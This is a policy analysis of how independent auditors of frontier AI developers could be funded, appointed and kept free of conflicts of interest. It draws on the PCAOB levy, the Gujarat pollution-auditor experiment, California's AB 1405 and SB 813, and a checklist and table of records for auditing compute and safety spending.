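Companies pay their own financial auditors, and both Illinois and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors chose the same arrangement for AI. A company can then punish a critical auditor by hiring another. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it and ignored signs of fraud. Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom helped draft the FRONTIER Act, told CNBC (2026) that evaluators who depend on large AI companies for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". Outsiders could look for auditors who agree to narrow questions, lose a client soon after criticising it, or rarely reach an adverse conclusion. American listed companies must already disclose a change of auditor and any disagreement that preceded it, and a law on AI audits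 could require the same.

Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly for embedded evaluators, though it said in its announcement that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

Under a levy, all developers pay into one fund and the body decides how to spend it. No company can dismiss the auditor, but a company can pay late, dispute its bill in court or lobby legislators to lower the charge. Koivula and Tlaie propose a voluntary version, in which each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at $10 million to $50 million per company in 2025. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. But a company unhappy with a finding could stop contributing, which is a good reason to make the levy compulsory.

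General taxation pays for the British, American and European government offices, so they don't need the companies' money. But they depend on ministers and legislators, who can cut their budgets or change what the money is for. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), the administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. It also asked Congress to cut NIST's total budget from $1,184 million to $854 million, excluding projects earmarked by members of Congress. CAISI's share would grow because it fits the administration's priorities, which include spreading American AI abroad and analysing Chinese models. An office that published unwelcome figures about American companies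 might fare worse.

British ministers can also change the AI Security Institute's funding without a separate vote in Parliament. Parliament votes on broad totals for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and DSIT (2026) warns that allocations within those totals may change during the year. The department's tables of its main spending areas do not show the institute separately, so outsiders would find a cut hard to spot.

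Donors can decline to renew a grant, or fund only the subjects that interest them. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists $22.7 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving in October 2026, and an earlier $2.7 million from it specifically for a public tracker of data centres. Pressure from donors would probably show up as missing audits that nobody had paid for. Critics can also use donors' views to question a body's work. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026) points out that several of METR's main funders have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put considerable money into AI risk research.

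Gifts from AI companies' employees are more awkward, since much of an employee's wealth may be in the company's shares. METR's founder, Barnes, once wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to such gifts if they excluded senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses all such gifts. Kahn reports that AVERI accepts money from non-executive employees of frontier developers. This is easier to defend because AVERI promotes audits but does not conduct them.

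Insurers, investors and large customers have their own reasons to want an audit. Brundage told Kahn that insurers might demand one before covering an AI developer or a business that relies on its models. The AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer, has donated to AVERI. Koivula and Tlaie think lower premiums could reward companies that accept outside assessment. They add that insurers may struggle to price harms that could be systemic and global, and that insurance would need the support of strong liability laws.

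An auditor that relied on insurers for funding might concentrate on whatever leads to claims and neglect the share of compute that goes to safety, because insurers can stop buying reports that do not help them. Public reports are also hard to sell, since few people will pay for something anyone can read. Credit-rating agencies used to sell their ratings to investors, but in the early 1970s they began charging the borrowers they rated, partly because photocopiers had made ratings easy to share. Insurers' fees could pay for extra work that only insurers need, but probably not for a public report.

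### A levy in practice: the PCAOB

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of American listed companies, is the closest model for a levy-funded body. Congress created it in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It is a non-profit corporation, so federal pay scales do not bind it (PCAOB, 2025). Companies still choose and pay the private firms that audit them, and the PCAOB checks those firms' work.

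The PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors choose a sample of a firm's audits, often the riskier ones, read the working papers and question the auditors. They also examine the firm's quality controls. The PCAOB publishes the faults it finds in individual audits without naming the audited companies. It keeps its criticisms of quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within a year. A public body that supervised private AI auditors could work the same way, recounting the chip-hours in a sample of their audits.

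Listed companies pay most of the levy that funds these inspections, in proportion to their market value, and brokers and dealers pay the rest. The audit firms pay none of it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator that oversees the PCAOB, set the 2026 levy at $306.0 million, of which listed companies owe $280.3 million (SEC, 2026). A company can hardly refuse to pay, because PCAOB rules bar an audit firm from giving a clean opinion to a company that is behind with its share.

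The SEC approves the PCAOB's budget and levy every year and appoints its board members. Since 2025 the main threats to the PCAOB have come from Congress and the SEC. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its duties to the SEC. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, ruled that this provision could not pass by the simple majority that budget bills need, and senators dropped it.

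Shrinking the PCAOB required no new law. Its budget fell 9.4%, from the $399.7 million the SEC approved for 2025 to $362.1 million for 2026, and the levy fell 18.4%. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget* reports that the PCAOB expected to cut its staff from 864 to 817 by the end of 2026. The chair's pay fell 52% and the other members' pay fell 42%. SEC chairman Atkins (2026), in *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*, called the new budget "an initial step in refocusing the PCAOB on its core mission".

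Eight days after approving the budget, the SEC (2026) appointed new members to four of the board's five seats. The new chairman supported reassessing the inspection programme, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026). He also told staff to seek public comment on changes to a quality-control standard whose start the PCAOB had already delayed. Meanwhile, the SEC was recruiting its own team to pursue auditor misconduct. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) says this may be a sign that the SEC will take over as the main enforcer, although the SEC has not announced such a plan.

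The levy protected the PCAOB from the companies that pay it, but the government could still cut its budget and replace its leaders. The 9.4% cut was modest, and the SEC can reasonably insist on economy when companies have no choice about paying. Still, the founders of an AI audit body should worry as much about who approves the budget as about who pays. A statute could set a minimum budget and require the approving authority to publish its reasons for any cut. American drafters have less freedom to protect the leaders' jobs, because the Supreme Court held in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010) that Congress had shielded the board's members too strongly from removal.

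### What existing bodies have to spend

METR has grown quickly. In October 2024 it announced about $17 million from the Audacious Project, a philanthropic funding scheme, as its share of a $38 million grant (METR, *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). Funding commitments to METR over six months of 2026 were about four times that, but they are promises, perhaps covering several years, so they are not directly comparable with the contributions it received in 2024.

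CAISI's budget is small even by the standards of its parent agency, NIST. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of Congress put its 2026 allocation at $10 million, out of $55 million for all of NIST's AI work. FedScoop (2026) reported that the White House's science director agreed at a January hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". A draft House bill would authorize $100 million a year for three years, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Bipartisan Bill Would Lock In $100M/Year for Federal AI Standards Body*. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

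The European AI Office has more people, but many of them do other work. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* gives the Commission's own count of more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the AI safety unit. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in the two units that enforce the AI Act and expects about 40 more posts in 2027. That would still leave them well below the 160 that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, a figure cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

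The last column of the table compares each sum with Anthropic's compute bill of roughly $40 billion a year, or about $4.6 million an hour.

| Body | Money | Staff | Anthropic would spend this in | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | About $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026; $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 | Fewer than 50 full-time | 16 hours (2026 commitments) | CNBC |
| AVERI | $7.5 million raised by January 2026, towards $13 million for two years | 14 planned | Under 2 hours | Kahn |
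| US CAISI | $11.0 million in fiscal 2026 | — | About 2½ hours | Gates and Szakal |
| UK AI Security Institute | Part of its department's budget | — | — | DSIT |
| European AI Office | Part of the Commission's budget | More than 140 | — | Agence Europe |
| PCAOB, for comparison | $362.1 million in 2026 | 817 expected at year's end | Just over 3 days | SEC; Thomson Reuters |

### An illustrative levy

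A new body that employed 200 people at an average cost of $400,000 a year each, and spent another $20 million a year on secure computing, would have an annual budget of $100 million. The $400,000 is an assumption, but a plausible one, since the PCAOB spends about $325,000 per employee on personnel and AVERI's fundraising target works out at about $464,000 per person per year, including its other costs.

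In a hypothetical example, five developers spend $100 billion a year on research between them. A levy of 0.1% would raise $100 million, enough to cover the audit body's whole budget, and each company would pay the equivalent of about nine hours of its research spending.

| Developer | Research spending | Levy at 0.1% | Levy if A stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 billion | $40 million | $0 |
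| B | $30 billion | $30 million | $50 million |
| C | $15 billion | $15 million | $25 million |
| D | $10 billion | $10 million | $16.7 million |
| E | $5 billion | $5 million | $8.3 million |
| Total | $100 billion | $100 million | $100 million |

The levy costs developers little, but 40% of it comes from one company. The PCAOB spreads its costs over thousands of companies, so no single company matters much to its budget. If developer A stopped paying, the other four would have to pay about 0.17% of their research spending to make up the difference, and B's bill would rise by $20 million. If the rate stayed at 0.1%, the body would lose $40 million and, after paying for its computing, could afford only 100 of its 200 staff.

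Interest on late payments, a daily fine, and a rule that a company must pay a bill before disputing it would work better here than the PCAOB's method, under which a company that hasn't paid can't get a clean audit opinion. A listed company needs that opinion to satisfy investors and the stock exchange, but a developer that disliked its AI auditor might be glad to go without one.

A legislature could also reduce the dependence on A by splitting half the cost equally among the developers. Each would pay $10 million plus 0.05% of its research spending. A's share of the funding would fall from 40% to 30%, but E would pay $12.5 million, or 0.25% of its research spending, and a smaller company would pay an even higher percentage. The proportional levy seems better, with a reserve in case a developer defaults.

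Basing the levy on research spending gives developers a small incentive to understate it. At a rate of 0.1%, a company that relabelled $1 billion of research as the cost of serving customers would save $1 million. The auditor's incentive needs more care, because under a fixed rate the body would earn more whenever it classed more of a company's spending as research. Legislators can avoid this by setting the total budget first and then dividing it among the developers, so that a higher figure for one company lowers the others' bills and leaves the body's income unchanged. Unlike the income from Koivula and Tlaie's fixed percentage, this budget would not grow with the industry, so the legislature would have to revise it every few years.

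### Multi-year budgets, reserves and pay

A yearly budget vote lets politicians respond to the body's last report by cutting its funding. A budget fixed for three to five years would make this harder. The law or settlement has to specify the amount for the body itself. DSIT's multi-year settlement sets its day-to-day budgets until 2028–29, but ministers can still move money between the department's programmes.

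In the worked example, a $40 million reserve would cover A's refusal to pay for one year, which might be long enough for a court to decide the dispute. Collecting it over four years would add $10 million a year and raise the levy to 0.11%. The reserve also needs legal protection. The PCAOB's 2026 levy is $56.1 million less than its budget, so it must cover the gap with other money, presumably in large part its savings. An approving authority could make a levy look cheaper this way for a year or two, but the body would be less able to survive the next dispute. The statute should limit the reserve to unpaid levies and emergencies, and require the body to rebuild it after using it.

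Funding alone does not ensure that an audit body can hire qualified staff. METR's chief executive said that its difficulty was finding qualified people rather than funds, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* METR then had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported similar trouble at the European AI Office, which had yet to appoint a head of its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser. Audit bodies often compete for staff with the companies they audit.

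A resource auditor can recruit accountants and data engineers as well as AI specialists. The $80 million for staff in the illustrative budget would cover 40 AI specialists at $700,000 each and the other 160 staff at $325,000 each, the PCAOB's average. Salaries at that level would attract political criticism, especially if the leaders received them. The SEC praised the PCAOB's new members for accepting pay closer to "the ethos of public service". A body could reasonably pay its board modestly if the law let it pay market salaries to the specialists who examine the records.

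### Free access and computing credits

An evaluator that takes no money from AI companies can still depend on them for free use of their models. METR, for example, uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from AI companies for evaluations, research and engineering. Developers normally charge for tokens, which are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. If a developer withdrew its free tokens, METR would have to pay more or stop some of its work. Outsiders would find this pressure hard to see, because the free tokens need not appear as income from the company.

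Free access to the model under test is hard to object to, since an evaluator should not have to pay a company to check it. The EU's code of practice already expects developers of the riskiest models to give external evaluators free access, as Kahn notes. Credits are riskier when the company can choose how much to give, or when the evaluator uses them for its general research. If one developer gave $10 million of credits to the body in the worked example, that would equal a tenth of the body's budget, on top of the developer's levy.

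The law could give the body a right to whatever access an audit needs, and require it to publish, for each company, the market value of everything it receives free. The body should buy its own computing for other work, such as sorting millions of job records. Donors can also help pay for computing. Coefficient Giving, for example, gave Epoch AI $600,000 for it in July 2026. Some cloud suppliers also develop frontier models, so the body may have to buy from a company it audits. In that case, it should pay the ordinary price and keep a second supplier ready.

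## Choosing auditors and preventing conflicts of interest

A levy stops a company from withholding an auditor's pay, but the auditor may still depend on the company for its appointment, other contracts or its staff's next jobs. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with a high potential to pollute must have a private auditor measure their emissions every year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the experiment with the state's environmental regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

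### The Gujarat experiment

The study covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that qualified for these audits, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one, in which each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

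The reform had four parts. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

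The colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system, where 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed compliance with the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported 73% of readings just below the limit, while the colleges found 19% of their own readings in that range and 59% above the limit. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from accurate reports. Some false reporting continued at plants under the reform, where 39% of auditors' particle readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

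Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the reformed plants than at the others. This suggests that the old system's incentives, rather than a few dishonest firms, caused much of the false reporting. Gujarat already had strict rules on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row and could lose their certificates for false reports. These rules didn't work well while plants chose and paid their auditors. Because the researchers introduced the reforms as a package, the experiment can't show how much each part contributed, although other evidence in the study suggests that paying for accuracy helped.

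### What carries over to five developers

Central payment would be easy to adopt for AI audits, since a levy would serve the same purpose. Random assignment would be less effective. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and more wanted to join the reformed system than it needed. With only three or four AI auditors in the draw, a developer could predict fairly well which one it would get, and it could try to stay on friendly terms with all of them. But even a draw between two firms would prevent the developer from rewarding the more lenient one with another appointment.

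Repeat checks should work better for compute than for pollution. A factory's emissions change from day to day, so two honest auditors can get different readings, whereas a stored log of computing jobs stays the same. If two teams count the chip-hours in one log and get different totals, at least one of them has made a mistake or deliberately misreported its count. Neither count would reveal a cluster that the company had left out of the log.

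Paying auditors for accuracy requires a true figure to compare their findings with. Chip-hours have one, but two careful auditors could disagree about whether a particular experiment was safety work, and a bonus for agreeing would encourage them to guess each other's answers. Accurate model tests would be even harder to reward this way. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), researchers said that test results often provide little information about behaviour outside the settings tested.

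The small number of auditors also weakens the threat of disqualification. Gujarat could strike off one of 42 firms without much trouble, but striking off one of four AI auditors would remove a quarter of the market, and some of the others might have conflicts of interest. Fines, and bans on individual auditors, are more credible threats.

The fall in pollution may be the hardest result to reproduce. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants in the study. No AI regulator punishes low safety spending, so honest audits could leave the share spent on safety unchanged. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

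### Rules against conflicts of interest

Given the Gujarat results, the most important safeguard is to take the choice of auditor away from the company. AI developers still choose their own. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors it had chosen: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can also approve each member of the assessors' teams. A developer has a fair interest in vetting people who will see its secrets, but a right to object could protect that interest. The audit body would name the auditor, the company would have two weeks to raise a security concern or a conflict of interest in writing, and the body would decide. Where no such body exists, the company's independent directors could appoint the auditor, as they do for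 financial auditors at American listed companies.

A ban on auditors doing other business with the companies they audit, as Arthur Andersen did by consulting for Enron, needs a threshold. A percentage of the auditor's revenue is a poor choice because it would let the largest firms take very large contracts. A $20 million consulting contract would be about 0.03% of revenue at a firm like Accenture, which takes in roughly $70 billion a year, yet it could transform the career of the partner who ran it. A fixed limit, such as $100,000 a year across the whole corporate group, would be harder to evade.

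Auditors should also not audit anything they helped to build. According to Mother Jones, Goodfire will use its own software at OpenAI to monitor training runs, debug unwanted behaviour and improve alignment (how well a model follows human intentions). That may be valuable engineering, but Goodfire would be assessing models it had helped to fix. A resource auditor would have the same problem if it had designed the system a developer uses to sort its computing jobs into safety and capability work.

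Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. For auditors, the rule should also cover members of their households and shares in rival developers, whose value might rise after a damaging report. Broad index funds can be exempt. Former employees are a more difficult case because developers pay them partly in shares, which are hard to sell if the company is unlisted. Anyone who still holds such shares should not audit that company.

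Waiting periods keep people from auditing decisions they made in their last job. California has chosen a twelve-month period, which covers one annual audit. Some company promises last longer, such as OpenAI's four-year compute pledge. A person who allocated chips under a promise should never audit whether the company kept it.

Auditors who hope to work for the company they audit also have a reason to go easy on it. In finance, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act partly addresses this by barring an accounting firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or chief financial officer worked on the company's audit at that firm within the previous year. An AI audit body could bar its auditors from working for a developer for a year after auditing it. It would probably have to pay them something for that year, or few people would apply to be auditors.

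Rotation limits how comfortable an auditor can become with one client, but it achieves little by itself, as Gujarat's three-year limit shows. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen supported compulsory rotation of accounting firms at the time of Sarbanes-Oxley. The Act instead requires the lead partner on an audit to change every five years. Keeping the firm but changing the partner suits AI, because a new firm might need months to learn a developer's logging systems, and every possible replacement might have a conflict.

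An auditor whose contract is about to expire has a reason to please whoever renews it. Apollo's first assignment at OpenAI is for six people over four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A single five-year term would remove the pressure to win a renewal. During the term, only the audit body should be able to dismiss the auditor, and only for causes such as misconduct or an undisclosed conflict of interest. A voluntary contract could come close to this if a company that ended it early had to pay the remaining fee and let the auditor publish an account of what happened.

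Employees who help the auditor also need protection. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. An audit mandate should therefore specify how employees may talk to the auditor and forbid the company from punishing them for doing so.

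### California's auditor laws

California is the first American state to regulate who may audit AI. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which requires auditors to register, and SB 813, which offers them a voluntary state credential. Neither law requires developers to have an audit, according to a legal summary on Mondaq.

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors must tell the agency which laws they audit against, what qualifications they hold and what procedures they follow, and report material changes within 90 days. They must also keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, long enough for an investigator to review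 a multi-year promise after it has expired.

AB 1405 bars an auditor from accepting an audit if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. Companies and auditors could dispute whether a junior employee's responsibility was "material". Licensed accountants in good standing are treated as meeting some of the independence and reporting rules. If an auditor breaks the law, the agency can remove it from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

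SB 813 creates the higher tier, made up of independent verification organisations. The FRONTIER Act uses the same name for its licensed assessors. Applicants must show the agency that they have expertise in assessing AI risks. Once approved, they must report each year on their methods, changes in their governance and any funding that bears on their independence. The bill gives developers a modest incentive to hire them. If someone sues a developer over harm from a model, the fact that the developer had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

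On 18 September Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which brought some deadlines forward by about a year. The agency must publish its criteria for the higher tier by 1 May 2027. Mondaq's summary gives both that date and 1 December 2027 for the opening of the register. The order also gave the agency until 16 November 2026 to recommend, with national experts, whether verification organisations should work inside frontier developers and check their safety frameworks.

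As written, these laws would do little for resource audits. California does not require developers to report research compute or safety spending, so an audit of either would probably not count as a covered audit, and the auditor would not have to register. A state reporting requirement would bring these audits under the law, but developers would still choose their own auditors, an arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

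### Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on the day of Newsom's order. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations, so Anthropic's investment is not simply a fee paid to Accenture.

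Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture helps clients adopt Claude and is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A report that damaged confidence in Claude could therefore reduce Accenture's sales, no matter who paid for the evaluation.

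More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter that same day calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". Their minimum conditions, quoted in AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, are that frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its payment depend on what it finds.

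Accenture appears to meet the conditions on ownership and payment, but it fails the one on other business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* also pointed out this conflict. Accenture would also have a conflict if it worked for OpenAI instead, because it had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI days before the Anthropic one, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). The quoted conditions allow a developer to pay its evaluator directly if the fee doesn't depend on the findings. Judging by the Gujarat evidence, this rule is too lenient, at least where the developer also chooses the evaluator and can replace it.

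Anthropic explained its choice by saying that the work was urgent, that no settled system for funding evaluators existed, and that Accenture knew how businesses use AI in practice. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* adds that the deal is non-exclusive and that Anthropic plans to try different funding arrangements with different evaluators. By 15 October, Anthropic had given access similar to an employee's to a team from METR, which covers its own costs.

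These are good reasons to pay an evaluator directly for a year or two, but they don't explain why the evaluator had to be a business partner. Accenture's findings could still help Anthropic and its customers. But a developer that wants to assure the public about its compute or safety spending should use a firm without such ties. Large consulting firms have many of the accounting and data skills that a resource audit needs, and a firm that wanted the work could give up its partnership with the developer.

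### The shortage of auditors

Finding auditors who meet strict conflict-of-interest rules is harder than writing the rules. Most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). Kevin Werbach, who directs an AI accountability programme at the Wharton School, told CNBC that the evaluators were "not robust enough right now". Some are growing fast. Vals AI, a start-up that builds tests of models, went from eight employees to about 30 in 2026.

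Developers may make the shortage worse. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes talks about barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, to protect trade secrets. Five developers with teams the size of Apollo's at OpenAI would need 30 people at once, more than half of METR's full-time staff. The restriction would also make it harder to compare companies, because no auditor would have seen how two developers classify the same kind of job. A central team could review samples from every developer without passing one company's records to another.

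Auditors with few staff already rely on AI. The three investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones. Using the audited company's own model to read its records would add a conflict of interest to those errors. Auditors should use another developer's model, or an open one, and have people check a sample of the results.

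A lifetime ban on former employees of developers would exclude Brundage, who once worked at OpenAI, and many of the people who know how these companies allocate chips. It seems better to make former employees wait before auditing their old employer, let them audit other developers in the meantime, and have them disclose where they worked.

A shared outlook is a less tangible conflict of interest, and a waiting period doesn't remove it. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. Embedded evaluators may spend months alongside a developer's safety researchers, with whom they share training, friends and often beliefs about AI. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, is among the critics who question METR's independence because of its ties to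 Anthropic's investors and staff. METR refuses money from AI companies, which addresses concerns about its funding but not about its sympathies.

In a resource audit, sympathy would bias how auditors classify work. A career alignment researcher may be too ready to count alignment research as safety work, and may undervalue work on fraud or privacy. The body could put accountants and engineers from other industries on each team, and have a second person classify a sample of jobs without seeing the first person's answers. The Gujarat results are mildly encouraging, since the same audit firms became more honest when their incentives changed. But those auditors probably had less in common with textile manufacturers than AI evaluators have with AI researchers.

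### Who checks the auditors

In finance, the PCAOB inspects auditors, and the FRONTIER Act would add a yearly government review of the market for assessors. Repeat checks like Gujarat's would test an auditor's work more directly. Five developers filing quarterly would produce 20 returns a year. If the body rechecked each return with a 20% probability, an auditor who approved false figures from one developer all year would have a 59% chance of facing at least one recheck (1 − 0.8⁴). At a 50% probability, the chance would rise to 94% and the body would do about ten rechecks a year, which looks manageable with so few companies to cover.

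Whoever rechecks the auditors' figures should not compete with them for audits. In the Gujarat study, the engineering colleges that did the rechecking were never allowed to audit the plants involved, so they had no clients there to win or keep. A national laboratory or a university with secure facilities could recheck compute figures in the same way. A public audit body also needs someone to examine its own appointments and declarations of interest, and the country's national audit office is the natural choice.

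### A checklist for judging independence

Few existing evaluators would do well on every line below. Problems with how auditors are appointed, paid or dismissed should count most, because Gujarat's other safeguards failed while plants chose their own auditors.

| Question | Evidence to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | The appointment letter and the list of candidates | The company chose the firm or approved each team member |
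| Who can end the appointment? | The termination clause | The company can end it without giving a reason |
| Who pays, and on what terms? | The fee agreement and a list of free services | Bonuses or renewals depend on the company's satisfaction |
| What other business do the two have? | All contracts between the two corporate groups over three years | A joint business unit, or income from selling the company's products |
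| Has the auditor worked on what it is checking? | A list of its past projects for the company | It designed the company's method of counting safety work |
| Who holds shares? | Signed declarations covering staff and their households | Unsold shares from a former job, or shares in a rival |
| Where do staff come from, and where do they go? | Career histories for five years before and after each audit | Several auditors joined the company within a year |
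| How long has the lead auditor served? | Dates of each assignment | More than five years with one developer |
| Can employees speak to the auditor safely? | The company's written policy, and its record of complaints | Staff need a manager's permission to talk |
| Which AI tools does the auditor use? | A list of models and the checks on their output | The company's own model reads its records |
| Who rechecks the work? | Results of past rechecks | Nobody outside the audit firm has seen its working papers |
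| Has the auditor ever reported bad news? | Its past reports, and what happened to the contracts afterwards | No adverse finding in years of work, or a lost client after each one |

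## Getting access inside the company

Even an independent auditor's findings depend on the records it can see. Most of what a resource auditor needs already exists, because engineers track jobs on the cluster (the linked chips that run a developer's work) and accountants track bills. The auditor needs access to several kinds of records because each has gaps that another can fill.

### The records and what they can prove

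| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster job logs, with each job's owner, project, chips, start and end | How many chip-hours each project used | Whether the project labels are right, and whether other clusters exist |
| Chip inventories, with serial numbers, locations and dates of first use | The most chip-hours the company's own hardware could supply | What the chips did, and how many more the company rented |
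| Cloud contracts and invoices | How much capacity the company rented, and from whom | What it used the capacity for |
| Budgets and accounting ledgers | What managers planned to spend on safety, and what the company paid | Whether the work really was safety work |
| Staff assignments and payroll | Who worked in safety teams, when, and at what cost | How people divided their time between projects |
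| Planning documents, such as requests for compute and minutes of meetings | What the company decided or promised, and which requests it refused | Whether teams received what managers had approved |
| Interviews with decision-makers and the engineers who ran the jobs | Why allocations changed, and where missing records might be | Any claim that no document or second person confirms |

Job logs are the most important records for an auditor to see. The software that assigns jobs to chips writes them automatically, so they are hard to alter for an audit without leaving traces. But people choose the project names in the logs, sometimes carelessly, so an auditor should also read the code or research notes behind a sample of jobs. A company may delete old logs to save storage, so the audit agreement should forbid this from the day both sides sign it.

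Invoices are useful because another company issued them, which makes them harder for the developer to alter. Planning documents are the best evidence of what a promise meant, such as whether OpenAI's 20% pledge covered chips on order. They can also show why a figure is low, which the logs cannot. A company might use 6% of its research compute for safety because its safety researchers asked for no more, or because managers rejected half of their requests.

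For its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. Existing documents are usually the strongest evidence because employees didn't write them for an auditor. Written answers are easier to use, but a company can polish them. METR tried to tell readers where its conclusions relied on non-public evidence, and resource auditors should do the same.

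The auditor should also be able to search the logs itself, through a read-only account. If the company sends a spreadsheet instead, one of its employees has chosen the dates, clusters and filters. A filter that drops jobs shorter than an hour could remove thousands of small experiments, even if nobody meant to mislead.

### Which assurance level a resource audit needs

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The auditor depends heavily on what the company provides at the lower levels, but takes less on trust and examines more of the organisation at the higher ones.

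| Level | Access and scope | Confidence it gives | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public information; mainly particular AI systems | Limited, because much rests on the company's word | All frontier developers, as a starting point |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information; risks across the whole company | Higher, because the auditor relies less on the company's statements | The developers closest to the state of the art, as a near-term goal |
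| AAL-3 | Deeper access, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Higher again | Early pilots; not yet feasible as a routine |
| AAL-4 | The deepest access | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Later pilots; not yet feasible |

An audit of compute or safety spending should aim for AAL-2. An AAL-1 audit could confirm that a company's spreadsheet was added up correctly, but not that it included every cluster. Auditing safety spending requires at least as much access as auditing compute, because the auditor needs research notes and interviews to judge what the work was for. Even an AAL-2 audit could not rule out a well-hidden cluster. Governments that wanted to verify an international limit on training would need something close to AAL-4, but a yearly public report can be useful without that much access if the auditor states that a hidden cluster could have been missed.

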